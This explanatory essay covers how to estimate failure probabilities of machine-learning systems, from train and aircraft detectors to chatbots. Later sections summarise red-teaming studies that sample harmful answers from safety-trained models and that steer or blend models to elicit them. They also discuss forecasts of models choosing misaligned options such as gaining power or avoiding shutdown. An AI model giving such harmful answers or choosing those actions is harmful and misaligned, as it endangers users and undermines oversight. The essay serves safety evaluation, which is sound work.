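Replacing words with synonyms avoids misspellings, but whether a synonym preserves the meaning depends on context. "Overdue" can replace "late" in "My parcel is late", but not in "This parcel is for my late father". Paraphrases allow larger changes, such as "Has my order been sent?" for "Where is my parcel?". These questions are close in meaning, but "yes" doesn't answer "Where is my parcel?". Nobody can list all the paraphrases of a message, and people may disagree about which ones preserve its meaning. If another language model generates them, the test covers the phrasings that model tends to produce, which may differ from those of the company's customers.

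The tester also has to decide when two outputs count as the same. Text-to-image models can produce different pictures from the same prompt, so an approach Zhao describes compares a set of pictures from the original prompt with a set from a version with altered text characters. For a chatbot, comparing the wording isn't enough, because differently worded replies may be equally good and nearly identical ones may give different delivery dates.

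## Can the missing distribution be built from operating conditions or a generative model?

Local tests examine inputs close to existing pictures, but an engineer also needs to know how often each kind of picture occurs in use. The engineer can list the system's operating conditions and estimate how often each occurs, or train a generative model on existing pictures and treat its output as the input distribution. An engineer can also draw test pictures from real operation without modelling the distribution.

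### Limiting where the system works

The maker can choose the operational design domain (ODD), which makes the problem smaller. On a railway, for example, the operator owns the track, can count every signal on it and knows from the timetable when trains pass. Weather services have long records of fog and snow. If the rules forbid automatic driving in thick fog, the engineer can leave thick fog out, as long as something on the train reliably detects it and stops the train. The engineer needs frequencies for a limited number of conditions, many of which other people have already measured, and does not have to decide which pixel arrays are possible photographs.

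Aviation guidance is moving in this direction. Pai cites a 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency among regulatory publications that propose linking safety targets to the performance of machine learning models. The data must come from a well-defined and validated ODD, whose description includes how often its inputs occur. Pai finds that the available guidance does not explain how to derive a required error rate from a safety target. For cars, he describes safety arguments in which a pedestrian detector must reach a specified level of performance in a defined environment, assuming its inputs meet stated conditions.

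### A distribution for a train

Wiesbrock shows how to build such a distribution for a self-driving train. He starts with an ontology, a structured list of the things that can appear and the properties they can have. In his example, a stretch of track has three to seven sections, each with a length, a curvature and a direction. Signals, stations and woods lie beside the track, and two roads with cars cross it. The weather includes rain, wind, visibility and the position of the sun. Wiesbrock divides each measurement into classes such as "short" and "long", so that every situation belongs to exactly one combination of classes.

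There are far too many combinations to look up a frequency for each. With five classes for length, five for curvature and two directions, each section has 50 options, so a track of seven sections has 50⁷ combinations, or about 780 billion.

The modeller therefore begins with marginal frequencies, which measure how often each property occurs regardless of the others. In the example, 10% of lines are urban and 40% carry freight, each season has a probability of 25%, and left and right curves are equally common. Wind speeds in Germany follow a Weibull distribution, from which a computer can calculate the frequency of "strong wind" and recalculate it if the definition of "strong" changes.

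Next, the modeller describes which properties go together. Some rules are logical, such as no snow on warm days. If 10% of scenes have snow and 60% are warm, treating the two as independent would make 6% of scenes both warm and snowy. The rule puts all the snow in the cold 40% of scenes, while keeping the overall shares of snowy and warm scenes at 10% and 60%.

Other rules are looser. The temperature *T* tends to follow a curve *F*(*t*) that peaks around midday, where *t* is the time of day. An algorithm then looks for the joint distribution *p* that keeps both marginal frequencies and makes the average distance from the curve as small as possible:

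$$\min_p\;\sum_{t,T}|T-F(t)|\,p(T,t)$$

Mathematicians call this an optimal transport problem, because it has the same form as moving goods between places at the lowest cost. Together, the solutions give a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each property's probability depends on the properties before it. For example, the program first samples the type of line, then samples curves that suit that type.

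With earlier methods, the modeller had to fill in all these conditional probabilities by hand, and adding a single class could require changing many of them. Wiesbrock's method recomputes them, which is its main practical advantage.

### How closely conditions go together

The marginal frequencies of operating conditions don't determine the failure probability. Suppose the sun is low in half of all scenes, half of all scenes are foggy, and a detector misses 10% of obstacles when both conditions occur and none otherwise. The failure probability could then be anywhere from 0, if the conditions never coincide, to 5%, if they always do.

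Wiesbrock uses a number β for how closely two properties are linked. Each pair of classes, numbered *i* and *j*, starts with a weight of exp(−β(*i* − *j*)²), and the algorithm rescales the weights until they reproduce the marginal frequencies. For the low sun and the fog, this gives the following results:

| Link between low sun and fog | Scenes with both | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Always together | 50% | 5.0% |
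| β = 1 | 36.6% | 3.7% |
| β = 0.1 | 26.2% | 2.6% |
| Independent | 25% | 2.5% |
| Never together | 0% | 0% |

Good weather records would show which row is closest, and Wiesbrock suggests checking such links with correlation tests. Other links are harder to measure. His example ignores all links between the vehicles, including that drivers usually slow down as they approach a crossing. That could matter a great deal for a system that must detect cars on the track.

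### From classes to pictures

The program's output is a description, such as a track with five sections, the first short and curving left. To turn this into a test, the program draws exact numbers from the range that each class covers. "Fast" might mean 50 to 150 km/h, and one draw might give 87 km/h. A simulator can then produce the pictures. The AI-LOK research project tried this with a rudimentary model of the railway and used the resulting scenes as prototype test cases for an object detection system.

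Drawing evenly from a range is also a choice of weights. If the program draws speeds evenly between 50 and 150 km/h, half of the trains go faster than 100 km/h. If it evenly draws the time a train takes to cover a kilometre, over the same range of speeds, only a quarter do. This choice has a smaller effect than in the exposure example because each class covers a limited range, and narrower classes reduce the effect further.

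The tester also needs a rule for when to stop. Suppose the target failure probability is *p*₀ and the tester wants to know the actual one to within *d*. Wiesbrock's simpler rule asks for

$$n\ge\left(\frac{1.96}{d}\right)^2\hat p$$

tests at 95% confidence, where *p̂* is the share of failures. The system passes if *p̂* is below *p*₀ − *d*. For a target of one in 10,000, a measured rate of about half that and *d* equal to half the target, this comes to about 77,000 tests. But a system whose true rate is exactly half the target would pass only about half the time, because its measured rate is as likely to be slightly too high as slightly too low. This is why the stricter formula, which limits the risk of wrongly failing such a system to 5%, required about 315,000.

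A detector can meet its target on average and still be dangerous for some people. In one of Wiesbrock's examples, a detector misses people with light skin in one case out of 10 billion and people with dark skin in one out of 50 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million, which is roughly the target. He therefore requires the detector to meet the target for each group separately. This is easy to test with a model of the conditions, because the program can fix the skin colour and draw everything else from its distribution given that colour. By the rule of three, each group then needs about 300 million tests without a miss.

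### What if something is missing from the list?

How finely should the modeller divide the conditions? Wiesbrock's answer is the uniformity hypothesis, which says to keep splitting classes until the failure rate is probably the same for all samples from one class. The failure probability is then

$$\Pr(\text{failure})=\sum_i P_i\,\lambda_i$$

where *P*ᵢ is the probability of class *i* and λᵢ is the failure rate within it.

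This sum is also correct for coarse classes, provided that λᵢ is the average over the scenes that occur in use. Someone who draws scenes at random from real operation therefore doesn't need uniformity, but someone who builds them in a simulator does, because without it the result depends on which scenes of a class the simulator produces.

Suppose that snow falls in 5% of scenes and sticks to the signal lamp in 10% of those. The ontology includes snow but not covered lamps, so the simulator never generates one. The detector misses 80% of signals with covered lamps and 1% of all others.

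$$\text{Simulated snow scenes: }1\%\qquad\text{Real snow scenes: }0.1\times80\%+0.9\times1\%=8.9\%$$

The true failure probability over all weather is about 1.4%, but the simulated tests give 1%. The engineer could find the error by photographing real signals in snow and comparing the failure rates, but would first have to suspect the snow scenes.

Wiesbrock admits that there is hardly any systematic way to find a sufficiently fine division. He recommends modelling as finely as possible, since any approximation of the population is better than none. He cites experiments in which even rough statistical models did much better than combinatorial testing, which tries combinations of properties without regard to their frequency.

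That is generally good advice, but an approximation can make an estimate worse. If dogs make up 60% of the pictures from the customer's camera, the cat and dog classifier's true score is 89%. Equal weights give an estimate of 90%, while weights based on how many cats and dogs live in Germany give 90.7%, which is further from the true score.

A written model can also be useful when some of its frequencies are wrong. Wiesbrock proposes using it as a requirements document that shows the customer which conditions the maker assumed and how common each is supposed to be. The customer can then object, for example, that the line has more fog than the model assumes. A test score alone doesn't give the customer these assumptions to check.

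### How low does the error rate have to be?

A distribution can be used to estimate a failure probability, but someone has to decide what probability is acceptable. Pai derives a limit for the No Entry sign detector from the harm a missed sign could do. Because the pilot also watches for signs, the consequences of a failed alert count as minor, and the aviation rules allow such an event once in 1,000 flight hours. Pai then uses a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine, to set a limit of four missed signs in 10,000 flights. With two signs on an average flight, the limit is one in 5,000 per taxi operation.

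The system fails if it misses the sign in seven or more of the 12 images. If each image is missed independently with probability *p*, the requirement is

$$\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}p^i(1-p)^{12-i}<\frac{1}{5{,}000}$$

This holds as long as *p* is below about 12.4%. Pai sets the requirement at 10% and uses half of the difference, 1.2 percentage points, as the permitted error in measuring it. A general inequality of Wassily Hoeffding's then gives the number of independent test images:

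$$\eta\ge\frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}=\frac{\ln 2{,}000}{2\times0.012^2}\approx 26{,}393$$

Here ε is the permitted error and δ = 0.001 is the probability of exceeding it. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it holds for any distribution. As Pai points out, a bell-curve approximation can reduce the required sample size, which would be roughly 6,800 for a miss rate of about 10%.

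Pai concedes that consecutive video images are not independent. He responds that he assumes independence only to set the requirement, and that engineers have to verify the finished system with realistic, correlated images.

An aircraft taxiing at 30 knots needs about 66 metres to stop, assuming the pilot takes three seconds to react and the aircraft brakes at 6 m/s². The sign has to be detected from 85 metres away, which leaves little more than a second for all 12 images, so they are likely to be hard or easy together. The engineer therefore has to test complete approaches to check the limit that matters, and by the rule of three needs about 15,000 of them without a missed sign.

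This scheme does not treat robustness separately. Pai regards a failure on a slightly altered or abnormal input as a sign that the description of the ODD and its distribution is inadequate. Unusual inputs then belong in the distribution, with their own probabilities. This is consistent with the formula for the failure probability, but the engineer still has to find out how often scratched lenses or faulty cables occur.

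### Combining a profile with local tests

Local robustness tests could provide the failure rate within each class if the classes are small enough. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) divides the input space into cells so small that all inputs in one cell should have the same correct label. It estimates how often the classifier errs in each cell, multiplies that rate by the cell's probability and adds up the results, as in the sum over Wiesbrock's classes.

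In their main example, a model classifies points in a square. The two closest points with different labels are about 0.004 apart, so they divide the square into a grid of 250 by 250 cells with sides of 0.004. They estimate the operational profile with kernel density estimation, which puts a small bell curve on every data point and adds the curves together. Areas with many points then get a high probability.

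Photographs would require an enormous number of cells, so Zhao and colleagues use a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each picture into a few numbers (eight for the handwritten digits of MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10). They estimate the profile from those numbers and test only the most probable cells. At their reported speed, testing the 23,000 cells for CIFAR-10 would take about 43 hours.

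| Data | Error on the test set | Average over cells, equal weights | Average over cells, weighted by profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square, main example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Points in a square, sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Points in a square, dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

The weights reduce the estimate to about a third for MNIST but barely change it for CIFAR-10, whose estimated profile is fairly flat.

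Zhao and colleagues take the profile from the existing dataset, assuming it is a random sample of what the system will receive. They acknowledge that this assumption may not hold, because people often collect training data with equal numbers of each class. They also suggest fitting the profile to data from earlier applications, simulations or the system's own operation. These data need no labels, so estimating the weights takes much less work than estimating the error rates. The operator of the street camera in Berlin would already have such data.

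The method is weaker at assigning correct labels. Many cells contain no labelled data, so it uses the label that the classifier itself gives most often in that cell. If the classifier is wrong throughout such a cell, the method treats the wrong label as correct and estimates a failure rate of zero. Zhao and colleagues recognise that their assumption is too strong where the classifier does very badly, and suggest asking people to label those regions once there is a way to detect them.

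Untested cells also limit how low a failure probability the method can show. Zhao and colleagues propose testing enough cells to cover, say, 99% of the profile and cautiously assuming that the classifier always fails in the rest. The resulting failure probability can't be lower than 1%. The method could show a rate below one in 10,000 only if the untested cells contained less than a ten-thousandth of the probability.

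The reported precision is also doubtful. For the main example, the estimate is 0.4891% and the upper confidence limit is 0.4899%. The limit should be the estimate plus 1.96 standard deviations, but the published figures fit only if the column labelled "variance" contains standard deviations. If it does contain variances, the upper limit is about 0.88%. Neither limit accounts for the possibility that the dataset isn't representative.

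### Weights that count twice

Dong and colleagues extend the method and try it on vehicles. One is a simulated underwater robot that has to recognise six kinds of object, such as a pipe and an oil barrel, in a water tank. Another is a real wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs. For the underwater robot, they compress each picture to eight numbers, pick some of the collected pictures at random and test small changes around each one. They then average the failure rates λᵢ with weights *w*ᵢ from the estimated profile:

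$$\hat\lambda=\frac{\sum_i w_i\lambda_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

This formula appears to count common pictures twice. If the collected pictures are a random sample of what the robot sees, as the method assumes, common scenes already appear more often among them, and the weights then give those scenes still more influence.

Suppose 90% of the pictures a robot sees show one scene, which it always gets right, and 10% show another, which it gets wrong half the time. Its failure probability is 5%. A sample of 100 pictures contains about 90 of the first scene and 10 of the second, and a simple average over them gives 5%. Weighting each picture by its scene's probability, 0.9 or 0.1, gives only 0.6%.

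The weights would be appropriate if the tested pictures came evenly from all cells and the profile came from a separate record of operation. The underwater robot's profile was relatively flat, so the double counting may have made little difference there.

The wheeled robot shows why a single local score is not enough. Adversarial training reduced its average precision, a measure of how well it finds and labels signs, from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues conclude that a loss this large on ordinary pictures can make the robot less reliable overall, even if small changes to a picture disturb it less.

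### A complete universe of poses

Computer graphics make it possible to define a set of pictures exactly, with a correct label for each. In 2019, Michael Alcorn and colleagues did this with three-dimensional models of familiar objects, such as a school bus. A pose consists of three angles and three position coordinates, and the label stays the same however the object is turned. They found that image-recognition networks misclassified 97% of the space of possible poses for objects that the networks easily recognised in their usual poses.

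This is strong evidence that the networks hadn't learned to recognise a bus from every side. But it doesn't give their failure probability on a street, where nearly all buses stand on their wheels. If 99.9% of the buses a camera records are in poses the network recognises, the network fails on the other 0.1%. A camera at road accidents would record more overturned buses, so the same network would fail more often.

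Even "all directions equally" has more than one meaning. Suppose a virtual camera can view the bus from any angle between directly below and directly above. If the program samples the camera's elevation angle uniformly, a third of the pictures are from within 30 degrees of directly above or below. If it spreads the camera positions evenly over a sphere around the bus, only 13% are. The set of possible views is completely defined in both cases, but the designer still has to choose how to weight them.

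### Conditions for text

Text has fewer predefined operating conditions than a railway. Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) call it practically impossible to construct an equivalent of the operational design domain (ODD) for a foundation model in *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models*, a white paper from Germany's Fraunhofer institute for intelligent analysis. Such a model has too many uses for anyone to describe its possible inputs systematically, so developers compare foundation models on benchmarks instead. For an application built on a foundation model, however, Mock and colleagues want the requirements and test data to fit the application's purpose.

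A delivery company could classify the messages to its chatbot by topic, language and the state of the parcel. One class would be "late parcel, English, already at the depot", and the company's records show how many parcels are late. But this class contains "Where is my parcel?" as well as "still nothing, its my mums birthday tmrw". A chatbot may handle the first message well and misunderstand the second, so the failure rate can vary within the class. The company could add classes for spelling and tone, but customers will also mention things that no list includes. The classes still help with planning tests, because they show if nobody has tested messages about damaged parcels.

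### Asking a model how probable a picture is

A generative model learns from whole pictures, so it seems to remove the need for a list of conditions. Some of these models, called density models, assign each picture a probability density, which is probability per unit of volume. An engineer might hope to use this density to decide which pictures belong to the input universe and how much weight each should have.

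Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found a serious problem with this approach in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019). When they trained density models on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, the models gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 pictures. This happened with three quite different types of model.

A coin that lands heads 60% of the time shows how an input unlike those that normally occur can be more probable than any one of them. In 10,000 flips, the most probable sequence is all heads. It is about 10⁷⁰⁴ times as probable as any particular sequence with 6,000 heads. Yet nobody will ever see it, because there are so many sequences with roughly 6,000 heads that together they have almost all the probability. A filter that accepted the sequences with the highest individual probabilities would accept the all-heads sequence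 first.

Charline Le Lan and Laurent Dinh go further in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, published in 2021. They argue that even a model with exactly the right densities can't reliably identify unusual inputs, because densities depend on how the data are encoded. If a picture's value *x* becomes *y* = *f*(*x*), where *f* is smooth and reversible, the density changes to

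$$p_Y(y)=\frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

Suppose brightness across pictures is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that every value has a density of 1. If a program stores the square of the brightness instead, the density becomes 5 for a dark picture with an original brightness of 0.1 and about 0.56 for a bright one at 0.9. The dark picture now looks nine times as probable as the bright one, although neither has become more common.

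The choice of encoding doesn't affect a failure probability calculated from the whole distribution. The probability that the brightness is below 0.3 is 30% in both encodings, and the probability that the classifier errs is also the same in both. But the encoding can affect the result of any rule that excludes pictures below a certain density. It can also affect the result of ranking small regions by density in a compressed space, as Zhao and colleagues do, since a different compression could put other regions at the top.

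### Drawing pictures from a generator

An engineer can avoid these problems by using a generative model only to produce pictures. Nalisnick and colleagues' models generated pictures that didn't resemble house numbers, even though the models assigned high densities to house numbers. The generator's output could therefore serve as a random sample, and the engineer would only have to label it and count the errors.

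Newer generators have made this approach much more attractive. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in many small steps, make far more realistic pictures than the density models of 2019. Many can also work from a written description, so an engineer can ask for a dog in snow at dusk and add pictures to a class that has few real photographs. Mock and colleagues also see generating test data as a new opportunity offered by foundation models.

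A generator can produce realistic pictures but in the wrong proportions. The mix depends on the training pictures, the descriptions and settings such as guidance, which makes pictures match the description more closely but usually reduces their variety. If dogs on the street are often half hidden behind parked cars, but generated dogs appear in full view in the middle of the picture, the measured error rate will be too low.

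The failure probabilities on generated pictures and on the camera's pictures can differ by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, so a claim about one failure in 10,000 needs a distance below 0.0001. If a program can tell real pictures from generated ones with just 50.1% accuracy, given equal numbers of each, the distance is already at least 0.002, which is 20 times too large. The actual difference in failure probability may be much smaller, since the differences between the pictures may not affect the classifier, but the engineer would need real labelled pictures to find out.

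Generated pictures are more useful for finding faults, which the engineer can then check on real pictures of the same kind.

### Testing on real operation

A system that is already running provides pictures in the right proportions, and the main work is labelling them. Testers can reduce this work by labelling difficult pictures more often and correcting for it afterwards. Zhao and colleagues mention a method of this kind by Antonio Guerriero, Roberto Pietrantuono and Stefano Russo, which aims to find as many errors as possible while keeping the estimated error rate unbiased. The three researchers later published a family of such sampling techniques called DeepSample.

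The model from the earlier example gets half of the dark or blurred pictures wrong and 1% of the others. If a tenth of the day's pictures are dark or blurred, its error rate is 5.9%. A program can sort all the day's pictures by darkness and blur without labels, and the operator has time to label 1,000 of them.

| Pictures labelled | Errors found, on average | Margin at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
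| 1,000 at random from all pictures | 59 | 1.5 points |
| 358 difficult and 642 others, each at random | 185 | 0.9 points |

In the second row, the operator weights the two error rates by each group's share of the day's pictures. A simple random sample would need about 2,850 labels for the same precision. The method also finds three times as many errors, which helps with fixing the model. If the program sorts the pictures badly, the estimate becomes less precise but stays unbiased, because the operator knows exactly how many of the day's pictures are in each group.

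Rare failures still take a great deal of testing to measure. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock considered how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. Americans had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death.

Driverless cars have since covered a substantial part of that distance. A 2025 comparison by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the driverless taxi company Waymo used 56.7 million miles without a human driver. At the human rate, about 0.6 deaths would be expected over those miles, so even a record of no deaths would be weak evidence about the death rate. The same mileage gives much better evidence about common crashes. A type of crash that happens once in a million miles would occur about 57 times, enough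 to estimate its rate to within roughly a quarter.

These miles come from real streets, so nobody had to model the weather or guess how often a dog runs into the road. But they cover only the cities where the company chose to operate and the software it used at the time. If the company starts a service in a city with long, snowy winters, the old record contains few of the scenes its cars will meet there. A major software update may also make the record less relevant on the old streets, because the new version may fail in situations the previous one handled well.

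## Can failure rates be forecast when the inputs are whatever people type?

A company that runs a chatbot has no equivalent of a railway timetable for the messages it will receive. But it has one advantage over the operator of a street camera, because part of the randomness in a chatbot's failures comes from the language model itself, and a developer can measure that part as precisely as the budget allows.

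### Which prompt arrives and which answer follows

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a program usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore get a good answer today and a bad one tomorrow. In the formula for the failure probability, the factor that was 0 or 1 for a classifier becomes *q*(*x*), the probability that the answer to prompt *x* is a failure:

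$$\Pr(\text{failure})=\sum_x \Pr(x)\,q(x)$$

The model and its settings completely determine *q*(*x*), and a developer can estimate it by sending the same prompt 10,000 times. The query distribution, Pr(*x*), depends on what people type.

Suppose a delivery company's chatbot gives a wrong answer to "Where is my parcel?" once in 10,000 times, and to "still nothing, its my mums birthday tmrw" once in 50 times. If customers send only these two messages and the second makes up 1% of them, the failure probability is about 3 in 10,000. If the second message's share rises to 10% in December, the failure probability rises to about 21 in 10,000, even though the model hasn't changed.

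### Rare answers to one prompt

Testing only one answer per prompt can make a model look much safer than it is. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. They compared one answer per request, built from the most probable token at each step, with 10,000 randomly sampled answers. They used another model to identify which answers were harmful.

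| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These are small open models, so the percentages may not hold for large commercial systems. The last column isn't the failure rate for a user who asks once, because a request counts even if only one of its 10,000 answers was harmful.

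Sampling 10,000 answers for every prompt is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, which takes answers from an altered model that fails more often and then corrects for the alteration. They alter the model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal activations, which makes harmful answers more common. If *p*(*y*|*x*) is the original model's probability of giving answer *y* to prompt *x*, and *u*(*y*|*x*) is the altered model's, the estimate from *k* answers is

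$$\hat q(x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(y_i|x)}{u(y_i|x)}\,h(y_i)$$

where *h* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose the original model gives harmful answers once in 10,000 tries, the altered model gives them half the time, and every harmful answer is 5,000 times as probable under the altered model. Of 500 answers from the altered model, about 250 are harmful. Each counts as 1/5,000 of a harmful answer, for a total of 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives an estimated failure rate of one in 10,000 for the original model. If the developer sampled 500 answers from the original model instead, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful.

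In practice the ratios vary from answer to answer, and the estimate can easily be too low if the altered model rarely gives a kind of harmful answer that the original sometimes gives. Angell and colleagues matched the results of plain sampling on their test prompts with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method needs access to the model's weights, and its results depend on the judge. It assumes nothing about the query distribution because it takes each prompt as given.

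Pernice and Aranguri, in the 2026 forum post *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, also start from a fixed prompt. They blend a small model, Qwen 3 4B, with a version that no longer refuses requests, and measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request. The logarithm of this rate falls roughly linearly as the original model's share grows. If a blend with 40% of the original complies 10% of the time and one with 60% complies 1% of the time, extending the line gives 0.1% at 80% and 0.01% for the original alone.

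Their saving of up to 30 times concerns how well the method separates prompts that got at least one compliant answer in 100,000 attempts from prompts that got none. A method can rank prompts well and still be wrong about their rates. Pernice and Aranguri also warn that the straight line is an observation that may not hold in other settings. They used 200 standard prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and their method does not show how often people send such requests.

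### Prompts from a distribution that someone wrote down

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) study the other source of chance, the choice of prompt. They remove randomness from the model's answers by always taking the most probable next token, then estimate how often a random prompt makes the model output a particular token.

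They can do this because they specify the query distribution themselves, drawing the token at each position in the prompt independently at random. ARC's summary, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, gives examples such as strings of hexadecimal characters, jumbled English words, and "He screamed:" followed by random capitals and punctuation. The study covers eight such distributions and models with one, two and four layers. The target tokens have probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and each method is limited to about as much computation as 65,000 runs of the model, so plain sampling would almost never find one.

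The best methods again used importance sampling, searching for prompts that produce the target token. Correcting for this search requires the probability of each prompt in the original distribution. For ARC's distributions, this is a product of known token probabilities, but nobody can calculate it for a customer's message, so the technique fails for real prompts. It still works for answers, because the model supplies their probabilities.

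ARC also tested methods that avoid searching for prompts. They fit a distribution to numbers inside the model and estimate how often those numbers would produce the target output. These methods did worse than importance sampling, but ARC points out that searching for prompts is sometimes infeasible. If a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, no practical search would find a prompt that produces a chosen output, but the output's probability would be easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

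Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found weaknesses in this comparison. For the rarest tokens, the search often finds no suitable prompt and returns an estimate of zero. ARC's scoring rule gives an estimate of zero an infinite penalty, so ARC first adjusted the estimates with a fitted curve. Fitting that curve requires the true probabilities, which a developer would not have.

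The new method divides a rare event into more common steps. For example, a probability of one in a million is the product of six probabilities of one in ten. The method draws many sets of internal activations, keeps the 10% closest to producing the target, makes varied copies of them and repeats. It often beat the best earlier method of this kind when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the earlier method could do better because it tends to overestimate. The new method starts from a fitted distribution of activations, so errors in that fit carry over to the estimate. The prompts also still come from a specified distribution.

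ARC suggests a use for artificial prompts that doesn't require them to resemble real ones. A developer could choose a distribution *W* wide enough to give every possible prompt some probability, and then show that the model almost never fails under *W*. If no prompt is more than *C* times as probable in use as under *W*, then

$$\Pr_{\text{use}}(\text{failure})\le C\,\Pr_{W}(\text{failure})$$

because every term in the sum grows by at most a factor of *C*. This would replace the unknown query distribution with a single limit on how far it can depart from *W*.

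For text, *C* can be enormous. If *W* gives equal weight to all sequences of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, each has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴. If one such message makes up 1% of real traffic, *C* is at least 10⁹². To guarantee a failure rate below one in 10,000 in use, the developer would have to show a rate below 10⁻⁹⁶ under *W*. If *W* were instead a language model that gave the message a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, the requirement would relax to 10⁻¹⁷, still far below the one in a billion that ARC tested.

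### Forecasts from the worst prompts

Developers want to know how a model will behave after release, when it may receive a million times as many prompts as it did in testing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare LLM Behaviors*, estimate this from the prompts most likely to cause a failure. They define a prompt's elicitation probability, *q*(*x*), as the probability that it produces the behaviour in question.

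To make a forecast, the developer first samples test prompts and measures the elicitation probability of each, either by sampling answers or by calculating the probability of one specific answer. The developer then fits a line to the ten largest values on a suitable logarithmic scale and extends it to the number of prompts expected after release.

The fit relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues find that if *Q*(*n*) is the typical largest elicitation probability among *n* prompts, its logarithm approximately follows a power law:

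$$-\ln Q(n)\approx c\,n^{-k}$$

The constants *c* and *k* come from the test prompts. In a sample of 1,000, about one prompt in 1,000 reaches the largest value, and about one in 100 reaches the tenth largest. In the following made-up example, −ln *Q* halves each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

| Number of prompts | −ln *Q* | Largest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
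| 1,000 (the test) | 8 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 37% |

No test prompt fails more than about once in 3,000 attempts, but the forecast is that a million prompts will include one that fails more than a third of the time. The forecast is based on a line through ten values that cover only a tenfold range of rarity, and it extends that line by another factor of a thousand.

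Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for up to about a thousand times as many prompts as the evaluation used. The behaviours included giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals and choosing "misaligned" actions in multiple-choice questions, such as gaining power or avoiding being shut down. For the multiple-choice questions, a model wrote 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives a chatbot) for various jobs and personalities.

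The table compares the paper's method with one that assumes a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The errors are given as logarithms, so if the logs are base 10, an error of 1 means being off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Their method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts likely to produce a specific harmful answer | 0.76 to 0.84 (log) | 3.31 to 4.04 (log) |
| Chance of at least one such answer in use | 1.3 (log) | 2.5 (log) |
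| Worst prompt for misaligned choices, all questions | 5 points | 12 points |
| Same, if no test prompt passed 50% | 14 points | 18 points |
| Share of prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 (log) | 4.10 (log) |

Anthropic's summary of the work, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, reports the average error of 5 points. The 14-point figure is more relevant to a developer because it covers cases where no test prompt had yet made the model prefer the misaligned answer. Anthropic also reports that 86% of forecasts about dangerous information were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Forecasts this accurate can warn of a problem, but they are too rough to certify a limit of one in 10,000.

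The forecasts also helped testers choose between a cheap and an expensive model for writing attack prompts. Choices based on the forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was better more often. When the risks differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast-based choices were right 79% of the time.

### The same forecast for another mix

Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, and they changed only the number of prompts. This assumption matters because, in their attack experiments, the curve of maximum risk against number of prompts could differ for the same target depending on which of two models wrote the prompts. In one case, the prompts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a higher maximum risk than those from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and that risk rose faster as the number of prompts grew.

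The made-up table also shows how much the forecast depends on the mix of messages. Suppose the table describes prompts from people trying to get another customer's address out of the delivery chatbot, and ordinary messages practically never reveal one. If all of a million messages came from such people, the worst message would have an elicitation probability of about 37%. If only 1% did, the million would include 10,000 attempts, and the worst would have a probability of 1.8%. If a video about the trick then raised the share to 10%, that probability would rise to 14%.

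If one in 10,000 messages is an attempt, a developer who tests 1,000 messages has a 90% chance of sampling no attempts. In that case, the ten largest values all come from ordinary messages, and the line through them may fit perfectly but provide no information about the attempts.

Pernice and Aranguri suggest that the power law may depend more on how harmful the prompts in a dataset are than on how a model's answers vary. This wouldn't make the forecasts wrong, since Jones and colleagues set out to forecast over many prompts, but it would mean that a developer can't apply a line fitted to one dataset to another.

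Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst case on "unseen queries". If a share *s* of prompts has an elicitation probability above some threshold, the chance of receiving at least one of them in *n* independent prompts is 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ. They estimated *s* from 30% of a collection of rewritten harmful requests, and the forecasts fitted the other 70% well. The collection contained 25 versions of each of 309 requests, and they split it at random. If they assigned each version separately, as their description suggests, most of the unseen prompts were new wordings of requests already in the 30%, which is a much easier test than new kinds of request.

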